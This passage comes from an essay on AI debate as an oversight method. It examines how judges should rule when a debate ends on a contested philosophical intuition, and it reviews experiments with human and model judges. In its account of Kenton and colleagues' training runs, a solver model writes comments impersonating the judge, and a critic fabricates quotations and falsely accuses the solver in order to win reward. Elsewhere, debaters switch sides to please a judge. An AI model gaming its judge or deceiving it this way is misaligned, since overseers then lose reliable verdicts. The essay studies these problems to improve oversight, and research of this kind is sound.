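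Correlation between the premises can't explain the judge's conflict, though. The probability that all three are true is about 0.73 if they are independent, and between 0.70 and 0.85 however they are correlated, which is far above 0.10. A better model of the correlations would help with the ten papers, but this judge has to change at least one of the four credences.

### Weighing everything at once

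Philosophers have a rival procedure for this situation. John Rawls proposed that we start with our judgements about particular cases and with general principles, and adjust each in light of the other. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, we may give up either one. We reach reflective equilibrium when our principles and judgements cohere.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, most users of the method start only from what Rawls called considered judgements. The person making them should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the result. A more permissive view lets in every initial opinion, whether about a case or a theory.

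Norman Daniels developed a wide version of the method. Rettig, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes his 1979 definition, which asks a person to bring three sets of beliefs into coherence: considered moral judgements, moral principles and relevant background theories. The narrow version leaves out the background theories. (*Rawls’ Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* argues that Rawls's own account of the wide version was partly psychological, whereas Daniels deliberately made his non-psychological.)

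A judge using the wide version would consider all four population claims together, along with anything psychologists know about how people react to such cases. The judge would have to lower the credences by at least 0.6 in total, and could do so in many ways.

| | Addition | Equality | Transitivity | Denial | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences before | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| A judge who gives up the denial | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
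| A judge who keeps the denial | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

Both results are within the limit, but the judge who gives up the denial is 70% confident that Alice is right, and the judge who keeps it is 90% confident that she is wrong. They can't determine from coherence alone who has made the better adjustment.

Critics say that the method merely makes a person's prejudices consistent. Millgram's *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014) discusses the complaint that the method is too conservative, and cites the suggestion that philosophers moved from the narrow version to the wide one to meet it. Weatherson's example of slavery illustrates the complaint. A slaveholder whose judgements, principles and theories of human nature all supported slavery might find little to revise. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method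 as an account of justification, not truth. On that account, a person in equilibrium could have justified but false beliefs.

*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the wide version. It argues that background theories and other people's beliefs can correct bias in considered judgements, and that critics who want the method to pick out one theory wrongly assume we could settle such matters without relying on judgement. The first reply would challenge the slaveholder, who would have to consider the beliefs of the people he enslaved. The second is a problem for anyone who hoped that debate would end in a decisive check, because if it is right, nothing outside our judgements could settle the denial the way factoring settled the claim about 15.

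Widening the method also makes its advice less specific. If every theory and argument is relevant, seeking equilibrium comes close to considering all the arguments on their merits. Few would disagree with doing that, but it would give a judge little guidance on what to do next.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, suggests defining alignment through reflective equilibrium, which it describes as the answers people would give if they could avoid their biases, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. It presents debate as a method for trying to reach those answers. This definition concerns what people would conclude under ideal conditions, whereas Rawls and Daniels describe how to adjust beliefs to each other. But someone with unlimited time and knowledge would presumably notice that the four population claims conflict.

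Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and expect disagreements to persist even there. They also describe debate as an amplifier, which may help judges reach better conclusions than they would alone if they are willing to correct a bias when a debater points it out, but may make them more biased if they welcome statements that reinforce it. If the goal is a set of beliefs that people would hold after considering everything, rewarding Alice for the addition claim in one debate and Bob for the denial in another would train AI systems towards a set that nobody could coherently hold.

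### Asking which claim to give up

The debaters could repair this by changing the leaf claim. Once they notice the conflict, they could ask the judge, "Which of these four claims should we give up?" The judge can verify that the four are inconsistent by following Alice's argument, and this step is as secure as the check on 15. Debaters can then no longer win by hiding three of the claims.

If exactly one claim is false, and the judge's doubts about the four are otherwise independent, the chance that a particular claim is the false one is proportional to (1 − c)/c, where c is the judge's original credence in it. This gives the equality claim a 39% chance of being false, the addition claim and the denial 25% each, and transitivity 12%. The equality claim is the most likely to be false, although it is still more likely to be true than false. Alice is right about Z only if the denial is false,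 so she has a 25% chance of being right, and Bob should win.

Small changes in the judge's probabilities can change this result, and so can the way it is interpreted. If the judge had given the denial 0.80 instead of 0.90, its chance of being the false claim would rise to about 42%, higher than any other claim's. Under a protocol that rejects the most doubtful claim, the result would be that Z is better than A. But there would still be a 58% chance that one of Alice's premises was false and that Z was not better. The debaters would have to agree in advance whether the root question is decided by the most doubtful claim or by the overall probability that Z is better.

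A judge who can't estimate such figures might still be able to compare claims two at a time. As in the vacation debate, Alice would name the claim to give up, and Bob would name a better candidate if he could find one. This works only if the judge's comparisons are transitive. If the judge would rather give up the denial than the equality claim, the equality claim than the addition claim, and the addition claim than the denial, Bob will have a winning reply whichever claim Alice names.

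Either way, the judge needs to hear the case for each claim. Huemer lists five reasons that favour giving up an intuition: it conflicts with other intuitions that are firm and widely shared; a plausible theory explains how people came to make the mistake; more than one independent argument counts against it; it lacks support from other intuitions or a good theory; and there is a natural explanation of why its opposite would be true. He thinks all five apply to the denial.

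The first consideration supports Huemer's case less than it might seem to, because each of the four claims conflicts with the other three. The possible explanations of error are more useful. Huemer suggests that when we compare A and Z, we may imagine living in each, and we would all rather live in A. But that preference is not evidence about the value of giving many more people a life. He also cites the philosopher John Broome's warning against relying on intuitions about very large numbers, since numbers beyond a certain size feel much the same.

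Debaters could use smaller numbers to test whether confusion about millions explains the judge's intuition. The same conflict arises if A has ten people at 100, A+ has those ten at 101 and 990 others at 1, and Z has 1,000 people at 3. If the judge still thinks Z is worse than A, that confusion can't be the whole explanation. Bob could also look for biases on the other side. A judge who imagines being one of the original million will prefer A+ to A, so the same habit could make the addition claim seem more secure than it is.

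The repaired debate is therefore useful, but it is no longer about one small claim. Bowkis and colleagues think it is still worth splitting up a hard question if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Some parts probably are easier, such as whether the numbers affect the judge's reaction. But the judge has to consider all four claims together to decide how much that discovery should lower the credence in the denial, and whether that credence should fall by more than the credence in the equality claim.

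### Whether one intuition may decide the matter

Philosophers disagree about how much weight the denial deserves. Cowie (2017) says that philosophers generally regard the repugnant conclusion as a major challenge to classical utilitarianism, which implies that Z is better than A because Z has more total welfare. On that view, conflicting with the denial is a serious problem for a theory, and some philosophers have been willing to give up almost anything else to find a theory that avoids the conclusion.

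*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, against requiring theories to avoid the repugnant conclusion. They say that a theory that implies the conclusion can still be minimally adequate, and that its other properties may prove decisive. They also say that we need not doubt that ethics is coherent just because plausible principles lead to the conclusion. They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

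The signatories reached this position in different ways. Some distrust the intuition for Huemer's reasons, and add that we are bad at adding up many small benefits, or that we may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to assess the conclusion. If they are right, Alice and Bob should have asked what a welfare level of 3 means before the judge answered anything. Another group points out that the conclusion concerns populations that could probably never exist, and holds that a theory's consequences in realistic cases may matter more to a reflective equilibrium than its consequences for worlds like Z.

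Parfit later changed his mind about part of his reasoning. Zuber and colleagues quote him as writing in 2017, "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." Huemer is slightly more permissive and thinks it can be rational to reject a premise simply because the conclusion is very implausible.

The signatures show that many specialists don't treat the denial as non-negotiable. They don't show how many do, because the statement was not a survey and philosophers who disagreed had no reason to sign. A judge who accepted the statement could not reject classical utilitarianism just because Z seems worse than A. But the judge would also have no reason yet to declare Alice the winner, since the signatories don't claim her conclusion is true.

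## Experiments in which people and models judged debates

The judge who accepted all four population claims is fictional. Experiments can test whether real judges contradict themselves in this way and whether debate improves their answers. Researchers usually run these experiments on questions with known answers so they can tell how well the judges did. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about contested leaf claims, which informed people disagree about and no check can settle.

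### Whether debate can correct a judge's bias

Irving and colleagues wondered in 2018 whether debate could correct people's mistaken moral sentiments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains why that is hard to test. Researchers can't measure whether debate produced the right answer without an independent source of truth, and if they had one, they would train AI systems on it directly. Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge can't, and moving to value-laden ones later. They also want each test question to involve some facts that the judge can check. When a debate ends in "this seems wrong", the experimenters have no known answer to compare with the judge's verdict, and the judge has no facts to check.

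Irving and Askell suggest a partial way round the problem, using an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, giving otherwise identical applicants either white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell propose adding a few steps of debate to the question of whether to call an applicant back. Most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name, so if the gap in replies shrank after a debate, the judges would have improved in that respect, even though nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves a call. Like Greene's argument about personal force, this test needs a moral premise, but few people would dispute this one.

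Irving and Askell see debate as an amplifier, so they suggest that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate removes judges' biases and below which it worsens those biases. They say this threshold model is "only intuition". The threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

They hoped researchers could find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, the amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals year after year. We can identify good forecasters because events show who was right. Researchers could select judges of physics debates in a similar way, but would then have to find out whether the skill carries over to ethics, where they have no known results to check the judges' decisions against.

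### Physics debates with a ten-minute limit

The 2019 debates at OpenAI are the main trial of narrowing with human debaters. Barnes and colleagues took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have an obvious, systematic advantage, not just a statistical edge.

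In the early debates, debaters alternated free statements of up to 350 characters. Even very smart and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or drew attention away from the weak part of the argument. The team responded with narrowing and then cross-examination, but was still finding faults in its rules at the end of the year. The trials are therefore better evidence of how narrowing fails than of how accurate judges would be under a finished protocol.

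In one of these failures, dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to a wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they presented their own, which is one reason the later rules have both sides argue at once. This failure matters a great deal for philosophy. The experimenters could recognise a bad breakdown in physics because they knew the answer, but the judge in the population debate has no known answer to use in checking whether Alice or Bob broke the problem down badly.

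The team's choice of questions also kept intuitions out. They had trouble with a question about slinkies (toy springs) because videos clearly show what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater can only report that something is true without knowing why, so they decided to avoid such questions. A debater defending a bare intuition is in the same position, but without a video as evidence. The team also wanted questions with only one defensible answer, so their leaf claims were hard for the judge but not contested.

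At Ought, another research organisation, teams of people split questions into parts and combined the answers to imitate a training method closely related to debate. Irving and Askell expected lessons about how people handle one method to partly apply to the other.

### What a critic adds for a weaker judge

Later experiments mostly used language models as debaters and no longer narrowed the dispute to a single claim. In studies from 2023 and 2024, the debaters could often read a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges who could not read the text were more accurate with a debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. On some tasks in a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, the debaters had no information that the judge lacked,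 and the benefits of debate were smaller and less consistent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate loses much of its advantage when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passage. A judge of the footbridge case already has the whole story, so debaters can't help in this way.

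In their own experiment, the judge sees everything. A stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, the same model acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this setup with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

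| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

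The two small changes are within the range of chance. In the other three pairings, the judge improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions, because the critic could point to something definite, such as an input on which the program fails. Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge verifies what it says. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic, treating the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. With only five pairings, they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

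For the claim "it is wrong to push him", neither condition is easy to meet. Nobody can measure whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong acts, and once the debaters have run out of reasons, the critic can offer only testimony. A critic could still help earlier in the debate, by showing that Alice had misdescribed the case or changed the meaning of a word. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judges' scores, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique. The experiment didn't include narrowing, so the benefit came without it, but the result isn't evidence against it.

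### Training debaters against a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters on the verdicts of a smaller model, which did not change during training. One copy of the stronger model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a score of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

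Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, because people who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

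The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its judging held up better with a critic than without one, and best when the solver could reply to the critic. With that reply, the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge had produced. If there is a level of ability below which debate makes a judge worse, this judge was not below it, at least in mathematics.

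Less encouragingly, the critic trained with the weakened judge learned to make up quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect with either judge, because it earned more reward by attacking them. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but they think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Short limits also make it harder to explain subtle mistakes, which are common in philosophy.

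The critic also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as a problem that didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex. This seldom won most of the judge's votes, because the intended answer was usually clear. In a debate about knowledge or moral wrongness, the same complaint could be a serious objection or a way of avoiding the question, and the judge would have no intended answer to help tell which. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that without an objective truth to anchor the debate, it may be much harder for a model to distinguish plausible arguments from sound ones.

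### Judges who start with a wrong belief

A judge of a philosophical debate usually already has an opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges with prior opinions on factual questions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic airliners. They recruited 507 people so that about half began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In the debate conditions, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in a pair over three turns of up to 100 words each.

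Among people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Among those who heard a single adviser, it did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The percentages imply that the debate group had only 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debates therefore corrected some wrong beliefs but did not make the judges reliable.

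Models responded less consistently. With no belief implanted, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance.

The experiments with implanted beliefs bear more directly on Irving and Askell's hypothesis. Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, as we would expect if debate amplifies the judge's initial leaning. GPT-5.2 with a false belief also got worse, falling from 16.7% to 5.6%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and the human judges, who started below 50%, also improved, so debate doesn't always harm a judge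 who starts with a wrong belief. Carro and colleagues told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

Using several judges helped people but not models. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion favoured the majority whether or not it was right. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion moved them towards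 the truth. The researchers could tell these two kinds of panel apart because they knew which statements were true. Agreement alone might not distinguish them after a discussion of the footbridge, since both might report the same level.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. The participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew GPT-4 was usually right, but not that its accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

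On average, the participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The research still helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But several explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model and had concluded that it must be right. A judge who reasons this way will do badly with an intuition. No document could prove that it is permissible to push the man, so a judge who already thinks it is wrong could search for contrary evidence, find none, and become more confident for no good reason.

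The main experiment did not involve debate, but in an earlier one with 192 people and an older model, half of the participants also saw one argument for each answer. This half were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model and 75% for the model alone. A single exchange of arguments therefore didn't help people do better than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues note that their results provide little evidence about stronger protocols, such as debates with several turns.

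### Debates on questions without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, dropped the requirement that questions have a known answer. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, along with opinion questions such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models each question five times and then in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. They counted a model's most common answer as its belief. The models then debated each other over three turns each, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

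The researchers reasoned that someone lies only by defending something they believe to be false. By that definition, if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, models should do better when they defend their own views. All four models did have higher persuasion ratings when arguing for what they had said they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told who had made them, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

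Carro and colleagues take the persuasion result as support for the idea behind debate, but the models' advantage when defending their own beliefs may have come from agreeing with the judge rather than from sincerity. If the judge shares most of the debaters' moral views, debaters who argue for what they believe are usually telling the judge what it already thinks. The researchers didn't measure the judge's views in advance, but they concluded from its verdicts that its prior beliefs probably had a substantial influence.

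Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to the model as someone likely to reject its own view, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice, and asked which side it wanted to defend. Models changed sides much more often than when they had no such description, though the actual judge received no persona. If debaters can choose their answers, as in the original proposal, this tendency could lead both to choose the answer the judge prefers, leaving nobody to argue against it. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the judge favoured whoever went second in nearly every pairing.

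The experiment produced many changes in win rates, but nobody could say that any of them was an improvement. In the 2026 study, 41.3% of the human judges chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% chose it afterwards. If those had instead been the shares choosing "it is permissible to push him" over "it is wrong to push him", accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 57.6% if pushing is permissible, but fallen from 58.7% to 42.4% if it is wrong. The data would be identical in both cases, so we would need an answer key to know whether the judges had become more accurate.

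Researchers sometimes use other measures instead, but each measures something different. A win rate measures persuasion, and agreement with philosophers measures conformity to a divided group. Higher confidence may only mean that the judge has heard more arguments, as it did for the participants who researched GPT-4's wrong answers. It is an improvement if a judge changes their mind because they notice that they misread the story, but someone has to examine the reason for the change, since it can't be inferred from the verdict.

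The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues comes closest to measuring reliability when it reports how often the judge gave the same answer after different debaters argued the same question. Average agreement was 84.5% when both sides spoke at once, with 24 verdicts on each question, and 77.7% with a single adviser and eight verdicts. If these figures are the share of verdicts on the more common side, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 58% and 64% respectively, so the actual judge was fairly consistent. But a judge that ignored the debate and always gave its first opinion would score 100%, so consistency across debaters may show only that the judge was hard to persuade.

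### Narrowing one dispute in several ways

The physics debates narrowed questions that had right answers, and the 2025 debates took up contested questions without narrowing them. Neither can show whether the verdict on a philosophical question depends on which leaf claim the debaters happen to reach. A condition in the 2026 study of human judges comes closer. After a debate about one statement, some participants answered a different question on the same topic, to test whether what they learned carried over. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. But those questions also had true answers, and the debaters hadn't narrowed one argument to reach them.

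An experiment could use the population debate to test this dependence directly. The root question would be whether Z is better than A. Researchers would prepare four debates that begin with the same arguments but each end at a different leaf claim: the addition claim, the equality claim, transitivity or the denial. They would randomly assign each judge to one debate, ask for a ruling on its leaf claim only, and work out the root verdict from the protocol's rules. Alice would win if the judge accepted any of the first three claims, and Bob would win if the judge accepted the denial.

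No one needs to know whether Z is better to interpret the results. As with the résumés, the premise is only that something irrelevant shouldn't decide the answer, and here it is the path the debaters took. Let p₁ be the share of judges who decide for Alice after one leaf claim, and p₂ the share after another. Two judges who heard the same debate agree about the root question with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share for that debate. Two judges who heard different debates agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If we average the first figure over the two debates and subtract the second, we get

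loss of agreement = (p₁ − p₂)².

The following examples use invented shares.

| Alice's share after the addition claim | Alice's share after the denial | Agreement, same leaf claim | Agreement, different leaf claims | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| 70% | 50% | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 52% | 0 |

In the first row, judges who hear the same debate nearly always agree, so an experiment that used only one leaf claim would make the protocol look reliable. In the last row, they disagree almost half the time, but the choice of leaf claim makes no difference. The measure therefore separates disagreement between judges from dependence on the path. The second row shows that an effect can be sizeable even when the loss is small, so researchers should report the shares too. They would need about 100 judges for each leaf claim, or 400 in all, to have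 an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%. More people than that took part in the 2026 study.

The experiment would need several comparisons. One would use a dispute with a known answer, such as Alice's false claim that there are seven primes up to 16. She could make the debate end on whether 15 is prime or on whether 8 is prime, and she should lose in both cases. Any difference between the verdicts would show how much inconsistency comes from careless judging. A second group of judges would answer the root question without a debate, and a third would see the four population claims together. If judges in the third group gave up one of the claims, while judges who saw a single claim accepted whichever one they were shown, then narrowing the debate to one claim would have hidden the conflict from the judges who saw only that claim.

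Researchers would also have to guard against judges who keep their first opinion about Z whatever they read, since those judges would be perfectly consistent. Asking for a ruling on the leaf claim alone makes this less likely. Researchers could also plant a mistake in some of the debates, such as a word that changes its meaning between two premises. Attentive judges should reject those arguments more often.

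Prepared debates would probably understate the problem. Carro and colleagues recognise that their results describe the average case, not the worst claim a debater could steer towards, because their debaters defended assigned statements. A second stage could therefore test whether agreement falls further when trained debaters choose the debate's path.

The experiment could show which disputes are suited to narrowing, though a small loss of agreement would not show that the verdicts were true. If the four population claims each seem true to most people, the loss of agreement in that dispute should be large. In the dispute about whether the medical system understands medicine, the loss should shrink once cross-examination has settled what "understands" means, because judges given different leaf claims would then be answering the same root question.

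## Rules for what a judge should do when the last claim is contested

An experiment of that kind could reveal that a debate ends on a contested claim, but training would still need a winner, and whoever asked the root question would still want an answer. A judge can sometimes name a winner without answering the question. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to penalise a debater whose opponent has exposed a misleading statement, even if the original question then goes unanswered. If Bob had misdescribed the footbridge, he could lose the debate without the judge ruling on whether it is wrong to push the man.

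The judge may still face a contested claim when both debaters have behaved well. Suppose the root question is whether act utilitarianism is true. Alice says it is false because it implies that pushing the man in the footbridge case is right, when pushing him is wrong. Bob says the theory is true and pushing him is right. They agree about the physical facts and about what "wrong" means, and Alice's last reason is that the push seems wrong. The judge could go by their own reaction, pool the reactions of a panel, give a verdict conditional on the intuition, or abstain.

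| Rule | What someone checks | What earns a debater the reward | What the person who asked learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's reaction | Whether the push seems wrong to this judge | Predicting or shaping one person's reaction | Whether the theory is true, according to one judge |
| Panel | How many members find the push wrong | Predicting or shaping the most common reaction | Whether the theory is true, according to the majority |
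| Conditional verdict | Whether the answer follows from the stated conditions | Finding a condition that is missing or unnecessary | What would have to be true for the theory to be false |
| Abstention | Whether the arguments leave the question open | Showing that they do, or producing one that settles it | That the question is unresolved, and why |

### One judge's reaction

If one person's reaction settles the debate, the debaters have an incentive to study that person, and they can choose the wording and order of the cases to get the reaction they want. Irving and colleagues describe a problem that arises even without such tricks. Suppose Alice opens with a false claim that the judge already believes. Bob has a good argument against it, but the argument relies on a premise that he and Alice accept and the judge doesn't. Since the debate continues only on what the two of them dispute, nobody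 defends that premise to the judge. In the footbridge case, both debaters might assume that the man's body would stop the trolley. A judge who privately doubted this would be judging a different case from the one they were debating.

People also tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues collected some possible remedies. Telling people to answer from what they know rather than what they believe can raise their scores on science tests. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. One study found that strong negative emotions reduced the bias, so a judge who is upset by imagining a man pushed in front of a trolley may not be worse at following an argument. But once the debate has reached "the push seems wrong", the judge has no argument left to follow. These remedies could therefore improve the judge's performance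 at every earlier step without changing the last answer.

### Pooling the reactions of a panel

About 72% of the philosophers who took a side on the footbridge case in the 2020 PhilPapers survey would decide for Alice. If eleven of them, chosen at random, decided by majority vote, she would win about 94% of the time. A panel therefore makes the result easier to predict, but more accurate only if most people are right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Condorcet's jury theorem for this point.

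Majority voting also magnifies the effect of how the debaters describe a case, as does a judge model that always gives the more common answer. On Greene's figures, replacing the push with the nearby trapdoor would raise Bob's chance of winning before one judge by 28 percentage points. With a majority vote of eleven judges, his chance would rise by 64 points, from about 9% to about 73%. The organisers could avoid this by dividing the reward in proportion to the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did.

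Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to better judges, if researchers can identify them. One way is to check who usually agrees with the majority, but in the footbridge case that would reduce the weight of everyone who approves of the push. The other way is to use independent tests. Stanovich and West could partly predict belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness, and Torrens found less of it in people who were good at generating alternative versions of a premise. A test of that skill suits thought experiments quite well, because a judge who thinks of alternatives is more likely to notice what a story leaves open, and researchers can mark the test without knowing the right moral answer. But it would select for careful reading and reasoning, and the eleven careful readers might still disagree about the push as much as anyone else.

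The question put to the panel also matters. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. The right amount may differ between communities. They suggest asking earlier players how much the second player should return, not how much most players do return. A panel member who earns a bonus for siding with the majority has an incentive to predict the other members' answers instead of saying what they think is right.

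### What disagreement should do to the judges' confidence

Suppose two panel members have read the same transcript, know the same facts, and are equally good at spotting mistakes. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. One is 90% confident that it is wrong to push the man, and the other is 30% confident. Philosophers disagree about what each should do on learning the other's opinion.

David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out what each person owes. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other is more likely to have made the mistake, so each should become much less confident in their own answer.

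Adam Elga argues that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In his example, you and a peer judge the winners of a long series of races by eye, and nobody tells you the results. If you favoured your own verdict whenever you disagreed, you could conclude that you had been right more often and were therefore the better judge. Elga thinks this would be absurd, because your only evidence would be the disagreements themselves. If the two panel members gave each other's opinions as much weight as their own, they would both end up at around 60%.

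Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. If one reasoned well from that evidence and the other made a mistake, they are not in the same position, even if both had been equally likely to make one. The one who reasoned well may be entitled to hold firm or move only a little, because the original evidence still counts along with the evidence from the disagreement.

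The friends in the restaurant can use a calculator to find out who reasoned well, but each judge of the footbridge case will think that they responded correctly. So even if Kelly is right that one of them may hold firm, the organisers have no way to tell which one. They can identify some easier cases, such as when one judge thinks that the workmen could jump clear. The other judge then has a reason to discount that judge's opinion that doesn't depend on how the push seems to either of them. Christensen thinks you need independent reasons of this kind before you discount a peer's opinion.

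Elga doesn't think his principle requires people to give up their views on every controversial moral question. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related matters, so each may already consider the other unreliable on the subject, and therefore not a peer. The same is likely true of a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism, who also disagree about the surgeon who kills a visitor and about punishing the innocent. Neither has to change their view, and the organisers can't decide whose opinion deserves more weight without taking a side on the root question.

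The organisers should record the panel members' opinions beforehand, in case the members move towards each other. A panel split evenly between 90% and 30% might finish at a unanimous 60%, and without that record it would look the same as a panel whose members had all leaned slightly towards Alice's side from the start.

Moral theories could also take the place of people. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a parliamentary approach to aligning AI systems. In a moral parliament, as philosophers usually describe it, delegates represent rival moral theories, and more plausible theories get more delegates. This might work for a practical decision, but it can't help when the root question is whether act utilitarianism is true, because someone would have to decide how plausible the theory is before assigning its delegates.

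### A verdict with a condition attached

A judge who can't tell whether the push is wrong may still be able to tell what follows if it is. Alice proposes the verdict "If it is wrong to push the man, act utilitarianism is false." Bob points out a missing premise, since under act utilitarianism the push is right only if it maximises well-being. The verdict becomes "If it is wrong to push the man, and pushing him would maximise well-being, then act utilitarianism is false." The judge can check that from the theory's definition, about as securely as the judge in the prime debate checked 15.

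Debaters would earn the reward for getting the conditions right. Bob gains by finding a condition that Alice left out, and Alice gains by removing an unnecessary condition that Bob proposes. Suppose Bob wants to add "and if moral intuitions are generally reliable", which would make the theory look safer. Alice can reply that only this one intuition has to be correct. If neither can improve the verdict, they tie. Irving and Askell allow ties and expect them to be common between strong debaters if honesty is the winning strategy, because a debater who disputes a true statement would lose.

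Conditional verdicts also remove the advantage of arguing last, which decided the debate about the three populations. Alice can establish that if her three premises are true, Z is better than A, and Bob can establish that if Z is not better than A, at least one of those premises is false. These verdicts are equivalent, since both mean that the three premises and the claim that Z is not better than A can't all be true, so it doesn't matter who speaks last.

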